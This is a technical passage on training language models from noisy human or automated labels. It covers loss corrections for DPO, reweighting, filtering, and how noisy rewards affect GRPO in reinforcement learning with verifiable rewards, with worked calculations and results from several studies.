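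Angluin and Laird give a small example of how that can go wrong. Common cases make up 90% of the data and have 48% label noise, while rare cases make up the other 10% and have 60% noise. The average noise rate is still below half, and the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that is right on the common cases and wrong on the rare ones disagrees with only 47.2%. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore selects the wrong rule, and more data makes that outcome more certain. The estimated noise rate would be 47.2%, which would not reveal the problem.

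Average accuracy above 50% is therefore not enough. The judges have to beat chance on every kind of pair that the model can distinguish from the others. If the rare kind is pairs where a fluent answer hides a mistake, a capable model can learn to recognise those pairs and prefer the mistaken answer.

### Correcting the loss

Preference training minimizes a loss rather than counting disagreements. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show how to change a loss so that random errors cancel out on average. When both kinds of mistake are equally common, the corrected loss for a label that says A is

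$$\tilde{\ell}(A) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(A) - \eta\,\ell(B)}{1-2\eta},$$

where $\ell(A)$ and $\ell(B)$ are the ordinary losses for the labels A and B. It takes the loss for the recorded label and subtracts a portion of the loss for the opposite one, in case the label was wrong.

In the earlier example of two explanations of the Moon's phases, if the reward model already scores the true one, A, two points above the other, B, the ordinary loss is 0.13 when the label is A and 2.13 when it is B. With 45% noise, the corrected losses are −8.9 and 11.1. Since 55% of labels are A, the average corrected loss is $0.55 \times (-8.9) + 0.45 \times 11.1$. Calculated from the unrounded losses, this is 0.13, exactly the loss that a perfect label would give.

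The average is right, but the loss for any single label is now about 9 points too low or 11 points too high. Natarajan and colleagues allow the two kinds of mistake to have different rates, $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, and their upper limit on the resulting error grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$. Medical statisticians call the denominator Youden's index. At 45% noise in both directions, the factor is 10. Since this part of the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, compensating takes 100 times as many labels, which matches the $(2p-1)^2$ rule. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods still classified more than 88% of examples correctly.

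The correction matters most when the two error rates differ. Suppose judges favour whichever answer they see first, and are right 70% of the time when the first answer is better but only 40% when the second is. A classifier trained on these labels without a correction would always choose the first answer. The corrected loss fixes this. Shuffling the order in which judges see the answers also fixes it, by turning the bias into random error at a rate of 45%. Researchers have since built the same kind of correction into DPO.

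The method needs the noise rates, which the developer can't reliably estimate from agreement between judges but can tune as settings. A more serious limit for human feedback is that the method assumes the rates depend only on which answer is truly better. If judges err more often when the worse answer is longer or more confident, the formula subtracts too little from labels that favour longer or more confident answers and too much from the rest.

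Boosting, which combines many weak learners into an accurate predictor, is a different case from these results, and its success is no evidence that weak feedback is enough. A weak learner produces rules that are slightly better than chance, as are the labels from a judge with 55% accuracy. But boosting checks each rule against correct labels, then gives the examples that the rule got wrong more weight in choosing the next one. With weak feedback, there are no labels known to be correct to check against. Boosting copes badly with mislabelled examples because it keeps increasing the weight on labels that no good rule can fit. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that this problem affects a whole family of boosting methods, even when the errors are random.

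### Recovering scores from comparisons

A reward model has to learn each answer's score as well as which answer is better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0.2 points gives 55% accuracy, and a gap of 2.2 points gives 90%. Accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that the judges are careless or that the answers are about equally good.

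The number of comparisons needed to find the better of two answers grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the judges' accuracy and 50%. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, show that the number needed to rank a whole list is roughly the sum of one such term per item, with $\Delta$ taken from comparisons with the item's closest rival, multiplied by a logarithm. Most of the comparisons are spent separating items of similar quality, even when the algorithm can choose each comparison based on earlier results. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary for training a language model, since confusing two answers of similar quality does little harm.

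Ren and colleagues assume that comparisons are independent, that there is one true ranking, and that the better item wins more than half the time. Comparisons aren't independent when judges share tastes. There is no one true ranking for requests such as a metaphor about time, where judges like different things. And the better item loses most of the time when a bad answer fools most judges.

Random flips on top of the Bradley-Terry formula move the fitted scores closer together but keep their order. When the difference between two scores is small, a flip rate of $\eta$ multiplies it by $1-2\eta$, so a 40% flip rate shrinks it to a fifth. This affects the policy like making the penalty $\beta$ five times as large, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. The same thing happened in practice when Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of labels in *Towards Data-Centric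 RLHF*, where the reward models' predictions moved towards 50% rather than reversing.

Accurate labels are of limited use if the comparisons do not connect the answers. Suppose judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. More labels for those pairs cannot show whether A is better than C. If a single pair links the two groups, every score difference between answers in different groups depends on the labels for that pair.

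Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this idea to models that score answers by their features. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two scoring functions the model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ be the gap that $f$ puts between the two answers in a pair. They define connectivity as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}.$$

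$\lambda$ is close to zero if two functions can agree about the training pairs but score the test answers very differently, in which case the labels can't be used to tell which function is right. The limit on the error in the learned gaps between answers is proportional to $1/\lambda$. The margin, which is the true gap between two answers, also matters because the model orders a pair correctly as long as the error in its estimate of the gap is smaller than the margin.

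Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. SHP, a collection of Reddit replies, had smaller margins than Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset but more than four times the connectivity to the test pairs. Models trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Training on UltraFeedback itself, which had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, worked best, at 82.2%. These results fit the theory, but they cover only four datasets, and training on a safety dataset with a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity worked slightly better than training on HH-RLHF.

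Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the judges' choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. More data doesn't remove the misfit. In an artificial test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the preferences broke the formula and 2.8 when they followed it. The researchers warn that this misfit is likely when someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

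Developers can partly control margins and connectivity by choosing which pairs to compare. One common method generates $N$ answers to a prompt, picks the best and pairs it with another from the same batch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $N$ widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because nearly all the comparisons then involve the very best answers. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are plentiful. In one experiment, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs from batches of 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs from batches of two.

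This advice assumes that whoever picks the best answer never makes a mistake and can pick it with little effort. The paper puts the number of comparisons at $\log_2 N$, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A knockout among 16 answers has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would take about 31,000 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 simple pairs. The method saves effort only if a judge can look over the whole batch and pick the best at once, as people may be able to do with images. Weak judges would also undo the gain in margin. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, the best of 16 answers wins all four rounds only 9% of the time, while picking an answer at random would find it 6% of the time.

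## Preference training on deliberately corrupted labels

In theory, labels that are right 55% of the time can still teach a model, provided the mistakes are random and there are enough labels. Gao and colleagues tested this on language models by corrupting a chosen share of labels they had defined as correct. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the model it started from more than half the time.

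### The experiment

The researchers used T5-Large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned one copy to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and another to reply helpfully in conversations that Anthropic had collected. Each copy then wrote eight answers per prompt, and the researchers randomly grouped these into four pairs.

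The researchers used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on people's choices from the same dataset, to label the better answer in each pair. They then corrupted these labels in one of three ways. For random noise, they flipped each label with the same probability. For stochastic noise, they set the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores. Most mistakes therefore fell on answers of similar quality, and a larger $\gamma$ gave more mistakes. For Gaussian noise, they added a random amount to each answer's gold score before comparing the two, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

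They trained a model with DPO on each corrupted set and repeated each experiment five to ten times. The win rate was the share of new prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise, but fell below 50% when half the labels were wrong. Such labels are no better than coin tosses, and training on them made the model worse, presumably because random updates disturb a model that already works.

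The curve is probably steepest near 50% noise because a win rate counts wins regardless of their size. Random flips reduce the labels' lead over chance linearly: 80% of it remains at 10% noise, 20% at 40% noise and none at 50%. A model far better than its starting point can lose much of its advantage and still win most comparisons, so its win rate should fall fastest once the advantage is already small.

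The amount of data may also have helped. TL;DR has 93,000 training entries, and four pairs for each would make about 370,000 labels. By the $(2p-1)^2$ rule, these would be worth about 3,700 correct labels at 45% noise, which is still a useful dataset. A developer with 5,000 labels of the same quality would have the equivalent of only 50 correct ones.

Two common defences against overfitting didn't help. A higher $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, did not reduce the damage from noise and sometimes lowered the win rate. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the win rate significantly.

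### A gain by the gold model's standard

The gold reward model also scored the result, so the experiment can only show improvement in whatever that model rewards. If it had rewarded only length, the policy would have learned to write longer answers, and the curve could have looked much the same without any answer becoming more accurate.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO can recover a consistent preference from very noisy labels, but it isn't evidence that the preference was for substance. Even the uncorrupted labels were probably wrong fairly often by a human standard. In earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite, the preferences of reward models for TL;DR differed from the reference labels on 21 to 27% of pairs.

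All three kinds of noise are also random errors. The Gaussian kind most resembles a biased judge because it starts with errors in how the answers are rated, but each answer's error is independent. A real reward model that overrates bullet points in one answer will overrate them in the next. Gao and colleagues found that the three kinds did similar harm at the same noise rate and concluded that the rate matters more than the type, but this conclusion doesn't extend to mistakes that judges share.

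Stochastic noise did as much harm as random flips, which is slightly surprising because its mistakes fall mainly on close pairs, where they should matter less. Part of the reason may be that the two kinds of noise are similar at high rates. At 45% noise on TL;DR, $\gamma$ was 8, so even a pair with a gap of three points got the right label only 59% of the time.

The values of $\gamma$ also roughly indicate where ordinary human labels fall on the curve. When $\gamma$ is 1, stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the gold model's scores are well calibrated, the resulting error rate should match that of the people whose choices the model was trained on. The published settings imply a rate of about 21% for the summaries and 29% for the conversations. Both are on the flatter part of the curve, where removing some of the noise would raise the win rate only modestly.

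### Larger models and other judges

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two larger but still small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They randomly flipped 20% or 40% of the human labels in TL;DR and in HH, Anthropic's collection of conversations, and trained the models on the result. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had not supplied the labels, then compared the trained models with the starting models. With 40% of labels flipped, models trained with DPO without correcting for the noise still won 54.5 to 69.8% of comparisons.

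These labels contained human mistakes before anyone flipped them. If a share $h$ of labels is wrong and someone flips a share $f$ at random, the share of wrong labels becomes $h + f - 2hf$, because some flips correct a mistake. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% would raise that share to 45%. The noisiest condition in this study may therefore be about as noisy as the one in which T5 still improved.

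Two other studies reported less encouraging results for uncorrected DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made the label flips depend on the content of the answers. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) flipped labels at random but used a tougher comparison.

| Study | Model and dataset | Judge | Compared with | Win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% added flips |
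|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, HH | GPT-5 | Starting model | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | GPT-5 | Starting model | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | GPT-5 | Starting model | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | GPT-5 | Starting model | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | DeepSeek-V3 | Starting model | 67.0, 56.4, 64.4 |
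| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | DeepSeek-V3 | Starting model | 87.0, 30.0, 26.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | GPT-4o | Starting model | –, 62.9, 56.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | GPT-4o | Starting model | –, 45.8, 35.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH | GPT-4 | Dataset's chosen answer | 54.4, –, 49.0 |

Wu and colleagues compared the model's answers with the ones people had chosen in the dataset. The 49% in the last row therefore means that the model was nearly level with those answers despite the flipped labels, not that training made it worse.

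The collapse on HH_Golden, a variant of the HH dataset, has a different explanation, which is that the errors were systematic. Xu and colleagues scored each pair with a formula based on features such as the lengths of the answers, then flipped the label on every pair whose score passed a threshold. Flipping only 10% of labels this way makes nearly all the labels wrong on some recognizable kinds of pair and leaves the rest unchanged.

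The model seems to have learned the pattern of the flips. Trained without flips, it ranked 98.9% of clean test pairs correctly. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, it ranked 93.5%, 83.5% and 73.3% correctly, about what it would score if it preferred the worse answer on exactly the kinds of pair that the formula had flipped. Random flips at those rates would probably have lowered accuracy much less, because most labels on every kind of pair would still have been correct.

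The win rate fell much further than the ranking accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the model beat its starting point only 34% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they say is worse when the chosen and rejected answers come from different distributions, as they do in HH_Golden. DPO's weighting may also contribute, since it can give a minority of wrong labels a large influence on training.

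Pythia-1B showed the opposite pattern on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. After training with 40% of labels flipped, it ranked clean pairs correctly only 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance, so it had not learned to tell better answers from worse ones. DeepSeek-V3 still preferred its answers to the starting model's in 64% of comparisons.

Mistral-7B's losses are harder to interpret because there is no result without flipped labels to compare them with. A corrected method trained with the same 20% of labels flipped won 61% of comparisons, so the noise probably caused at least part of the losses.

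Random label noise can also make training fail when the model has little to gain. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models and had each one pick the best of 20 answers. For Qwen on HH, the chosen answer beat the model's ordinary answer 63.4% of the time with no added label flips, but only 43.9% of the time with 40% of the labels flipped. So labels that are slightly better than chance don't always improve a model.

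### Softer labels

Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. If a label favours answer A, its loss keeps falling as the policy's implied preference for A approaches 100%, even if the label is wrong. Label smoothing replaces the certainty with a target such as 90%. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described a version for DPO in 2023, known as conservative DPO (cDPO). When the label says A and the assumed noise rate is $\varepsilon$, the loss is

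$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A) + \varepsilon\,\ell(B),$$

where $\ell(A)$ and $\ell(B)$ are the ordinary DPO losses for the labels A and B. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, this loss is lowest when the policy's preference for A is 60%, and training pulls the policy back if it goes further.

This limits the damage if the model is large enough to memorize individual labels, but it doesn't remove the effect of noise. Suppose A is certainly better than B, and 60% of the labels on pairs like this one favour A. Plain DPO would settle on a 60% preference for A. cDPO's target is a 60% preference for A when the label favours A and 40% when it favours B, which averages to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$, so it further weakens a preference already weakened by noise.

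Wang and colleagues found that cDPO did slightly worse than plain DPO on average, but much better in the HH_Golden test, where memorizing wrong labels was a serious danger. With 20% of labels flipped in that test, cDPO won 62% of comparisons and plain DPO won 30%.

The same loss can use a different target for each pair, called a soft preference label. If three of four judges prefer A, the target is 75%. This has the same effect as training on the four votes separately, and it preserves the difference between a close vote and a unanimous one. Label smoothing discards that difference because it uses the same target for every pair.

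### Subtracting the expected error

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the classical correction for noisy labels to DPO. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts part of the opposite loss where cDPO adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If A is the better response in a pair and the policy's implicit score for A is one point above its score for B, the ordinary loss is 0.313 when the label is A and 1.313 when it is B. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the corrected loss is $(0.6 \times 0.313 - 0.4 \times 1.313)/0.2 = -1.69$ when the label is A and, by the same calculation, 3.31 when it is B. Since 60% of the labels for such pairs are A, the corrected loss averages 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

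The correction also changes the direction of training. Plain DPO gives a label for A a weight of 0.27 here and a label for B a weight of 0.73, because the policy already favours A. On average, the push towards A is $0.6 \times 0.27 - 0.4 \times 0.73 = -0.13$, so training shrinks A's lead. rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 2, to both weights. The average push becomes $0.6 \times 2.27 - 0.4 \times 2.73 = 0.27$, the same as with correct labels.

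The disadvantage is that the individual losses vary much more. If the implicit scores differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the corrected loss is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, the variance is 0.14 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 6 at 0.4, 25 at 0.45 and 625 at 0.49. It grows this quickly because the denominator approaches zero near 0.5 while the numerator hardly changes. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps its variance bounded without changing where its minimum lies. But this also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the model still needs more data to find the minimum. Their performance guarantee requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as training on clean data would, in line with the $(2p-1)^2$ rule.

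The guarantee also assumes a limit on the size of the policy's parameters. Without one, rDPO can reward memorization, because the loss on a single label falls without bound as the policy agrees with it more strongly. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the errors cancel out only if the model has to treat similar pairs alike. A model that can fit every pair separately may become very confident in the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

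Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. By the end of training, rDPO averaged a score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. This was an easy test, with a known noise rate and a single clear property to learn. As in the T5 experiment, the correct labels and the final scores came from the same source, in this case the sentiment classifier.

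Wang and colleagues' results suggest that rDPO also helps on less artificial tasks. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 10 to 21 percentage points higher than plain DPO's in their four tests.

### Predicting the flip

Another approach adjusts the model's prediction of the label to account for flips. If $p$ is the policy's implied probability that A is better and each label has probability $\eta$ of being flipped, the recorded label favors A with probability $(1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p)$. Training can then maximize the probability of the recorded labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with a 5% flip rate.

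Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss but set it aside because its average on noisy labels differs from the loss on clean ones. Wang and colleagues show that its lowest point is nevertheless in the right place, which is what matters for training. Their version, unbiased direct preference optimization (UDPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

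where $\Delta$ is the lead of the recorded winner in the policy's implicit scores. When the policy strongly disagrees with a label, UDPO treats it as a probable flip and gives it almost no weight, while plain DPO gives it the most. At $\eta = 0.4$, no label gets a weight above about 0.1, so the researchers also tested a version scaled up to compensate.

They argue that developers need only an upper bound on the noise rate. Their proof assumes that every pair has an answer that is certainly better. Overestimating the noise is harmless under that assumption, but when people's tastes differ, it exaggerates the majority's preference. If a developer assumes 40% noise, UDPO turns a 55 to 45 split in opinion into a 75 to 25 preference, and a 60 to 40 split into complete agreement.

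UDPO had the highest win rate in most of the tests. For Llama on HH with 40% of labels flipped, it won 85.6% of comparisons, against 84.4% for rDPO and 69.8% for plain DPO. On TL;DR at the same flip rate, however, UDPO won 77.2%, about the same as rDPO and well below the 82.9% for Dr. DPO, a reweighting method.

Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the same formula but estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. A small classifier estimates this probability from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is under the policy, and the gap between their implicit scores. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. If the classifier gives a label a flip probability above 50%, the policy is trained on the opposite label.

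This worked very well on the content-dependent flips that plain DPO had failed on. On HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO won 78.6% of comparisons and ranked 98.8% of clean pairs correctly. But the test favored FA-DPO, because the researchers chose which labels to flip using a formula similar to its own classifier. They made the task somewhat harder by giving the classifier only the length-based features.

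Human mistakes may not follow such a formula, and the classifier has no independent evidence of the right answer. The guarantee that the classifier will find the flip rates quickly assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences. If the policy has learned a bias that most judges share, the labels that contradict its predictions may be the correct ones.

### Reweighting by what the model believes

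Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues developed, reduces the influence of unlikely labels without estimating a noise rate. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big],$$

where $h$ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. In effect, each pair gets a weight proportional to $e^{h/\beta'}$, so a smaller $\beta'$ suppresses doubtful labels more strongly.

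The paper's worked example has one correct label with $h = -0.1$ and one flipped label with $h = -1.0$. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the weights are about 2 and 0, which effectively removes the flipped label. The recommended setting, $\beta' = 1$, is much milder, with weights of about 1.4 and 0.6. The formula favours the pairs that the policy already fits best, although the paper describes the method as preparing for the worst case.

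In the original paper's test with Pythia-2.8B on HH, Dr. DPO won 56.7% of comparisons without added flips and 61.7% with 40% flips. It would be strange if more mistakes improved the model, and the paper doesn't explain the increase. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Dr. DPO's win rate did not rise when they added flips, but it stayed well above plain DPO's. Dr. DPO's advantage over plain DPO therefore seems real, but the unusually large gain in the original paper may not be typical.

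In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B for three passes through a safety dataset and found that a small share of the pairs came to dominate the updates, while accuracy on other pairs stagnated or fell. CompassDPO tries to prevent this by reducing unusually high losses. After the first 30% of training, it also mixes the opposite label into the loss for a few pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy's own ranking, up to a fixed budget.

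The researchers trained four models on the dataset's own safety labels and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the answers. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate was 69.2% with plain DPO, 82.5% with Dr. DPO and 84.0% with CompassDPO. Across the four models, CompassDPO beat Dr. DPO by only 1 to 3 points. A separate safety classifier found that the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 26.6% with plain DPO to 4.5% with CompassDPO, so the gain did not depend only on GPT-4.1 mini's judgments. Dr. DPO reduced the share by nearly as much. The researchers report that CompassDPO helps especially when they deliberately flip labels.

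Both methods assume that the policy learns mostly correct preferences before it learns the mistakes. A pair can contradict the policy because its label is wrong or because it contains something the policy hasn't learned yet. If most labels favour fluent but false answers that careful judges reject, reweighting can reduce those judges' influence.

### Filtering and relabelling

Developers can also remove doubtful labels before training. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs for which the gold reward model was confident that one answer was better. A threshold of 80% confidence, or a score gap of about 1.4 points, removed more than half the pairs but consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise caused more mistakes on close pairs, so the remaining labels were more accurate on average. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made results worse.

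Filtering didn't help with random flips. They were as common on easy pairs as on close ones, so filtering shrank the dataset without lowering the noise rate. Real developers also have no gold reward model to measure confidence with, so they would probably gain less from this kind of filter.

Comparing each label with a second opinion can catch random mistakes. Suppose 60% of the human labels are right, a helper model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two would agree on 55% of pairs, and 82% of those labels would be right. On the other 45%, a third of the human labels would be right.

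Flipping every disputed label would raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the result would just be the helper's labels. It is more useful to flip only the human labels that are very likely wrong and to keep, remove or recheck the rest. Flipping a group of labels raises accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong.

*RLTHF* (2025), a paper on targeted human feedback, found that flipping suspect human labels improved results, which suggests that human labels contain mistakes a model can find. Flipping a label also replaces a person's judgement with the model's, so any bias in the model enters the dataset as a correction. Having people recheck the suspect labels costs more but avoids this problem if the new judges do not share the model's bias.

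### Results on natural human mistakes

Random flips are convenient for experiments because researchers know how many there are. Human mistakes occur at an unknown rate and may follow patterns, so results on the original labels are a better guide to whether a correction helps in practice.

| Method | Does the developer need to know the noise rate? | Results without added flips, compared with plain DPO |
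|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Yes, or tune it | No better on HH |
| rDPO | Yes, or tune it | Better on HH in two studies, worse in one |
| UDPO | An upper bound, usually tuned | Better on HH and TL;DR |
| FA-DPO | No, it estimates a rate for each pair | About equal on UltraFeedback, slightly better on HH_Golden |
| Dr. DPO | No, but it has a strength setting | Better on HH in two studies |
| CompassDPO | No, but it has several settings | Better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset |

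Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got the best results on HH by setting rDPO's noise rate to 10%. This figure is an unreliable estimate of how many human labels were wrong, because they chose the setting that ranked test pairs best, and the test labels contain mistakes too. FA-DPO has been tested on data with little natural human error to correct, since UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge and plain DPO already ranked nearly all the pairs in HH_Golden correctly.

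A method can do better on the original labels without correcting human mistakes. Wang and colleagues also tested IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and has no correction for flipped labels. On TL;DR without added flips, IPO beat plain DPO by 14 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen, while UDPO beat it by 14 and 11. So most of UDPO's gain there may have come from reducing overfitting in general. The evidence of correction is stronger on HH, where UDPO gained 5 and 8 points while IPO gained almost nothing for Llama and lost 4 points for Qwen.

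These comparisons had no answer key for the human labels, so they do not show how many of the labels a method discounted were wrong. Experts could check this by reviewing a sample of those labels without knowing which answer the original judge chose.

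## Reinforcement learning when the reward is often wrong

Unlike preference data, mathematics and programming problems have answers that a program can check, by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. Developers call training with these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models rely on it. Researchers can therefore corrupt the reward during training and still measure afterwards how often the model is right, without asking a judge which answer looks better.

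A reward only slightly better than chance can make a model more accurate if the reward's errors are random. Wrong answer keys do more harm because they reward the same mistake every time a question comes up. The evidence is hard to interpret because some models also improve when the reward is assigned at random.

### How GRPO updates a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model first answers the same question several times, say eight. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how each answer did compared with the rest of its group:

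$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right and the checker makes no mistakes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Finally, an update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong answers, in proportion to the advantage. A rule called clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one update.

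If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With an accurate checker, GRPO can therefore only strengthen solutions that the model already finds some of the time. The checker could be a person instead of a program, and her mistakes would affect the calculation in the same way as those of a faulty test.

### Why the direction depends on Youden's index

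A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative refuses a right one. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that earn a reward, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that do. Youden's index is the difference between them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1 and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. A judge who is 55% accurate on both right and wrong answers rewards 55% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, so her $J$ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a checker that rejects every answer is 90% accurate, but its $J$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

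Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of $J$ decides whether GRPO makes a model better or worse. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The chance that an answer earns a reward is then $q = \text{FPR} + Js$. A right answer earns TPR on average, which is $J(1-s)$ above $q$, while a wrong answer earns FPR, which is $Js$ below it. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ gives the average advantages:

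$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{J(1-s)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = -\frac{Js}{\sigma}.$$

If $J$ is positive, right answers have a positive average advantage and wrong answers a negative one. If $J$ is negative, both signs reverse.

The update acts on the log-odds of a right answer, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. A right answer with advantage $A$ moves $z$ by an amount proportional to $A(1-s)$, and a wrong one moves it by an amount proportional to $-As$. Weighting these by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an average push of $s(1-s)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $s$ by $s(1-s)$ times as much, so with a learning rate of $\eta$,

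$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[s(1-s)\big]^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so a judge with a $J$ of 0.10 moves the model towards right answers on average, and one with a $J$ of −0.10 moves it towards wrong ones.

### Slow progress and random wandering

Rad and colleagues say that noise slows learning, and that halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps. Under the formula, the number of steps exactly doubles when the model gets half its answers right. On harder or easier questions, noise also increases $\sigma$, which slows learning further. At a success rate of 10%, a model trained with a judge whose $J$ is 0.10 learns at 6% of the speed it would without noise, instead of 10%.

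These are averages, and single updates often favour wrong answers. Suppose four of a group's eight answers are right, and the judge is 55% accurate on each. The update favours the right answers in 48% of such groups and the wrong ones in 26%. In the rest, both sets receive the same number of rewards, so the update favours neither.

Over $n$ updates, useful progress grows in proportion to $Jn$ and random movement in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the same ratio of progress to random movement as with a fully accurate reward, $n$ has to grow with $1/J^2$. At 55% accuracy, this means 100 times as many updates, the same factor as for noisy preference labels. If half the answers are right, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers reaches twice its standard error after about 400 marked answers.

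A noisy reward requires more judgements, which a program can supply more easily than a person can. A program can mark hundreds of thousands of answers overnight, while collecting even 400 human judgements to detect one faint tendency is expensive.

### The code-generation experiment

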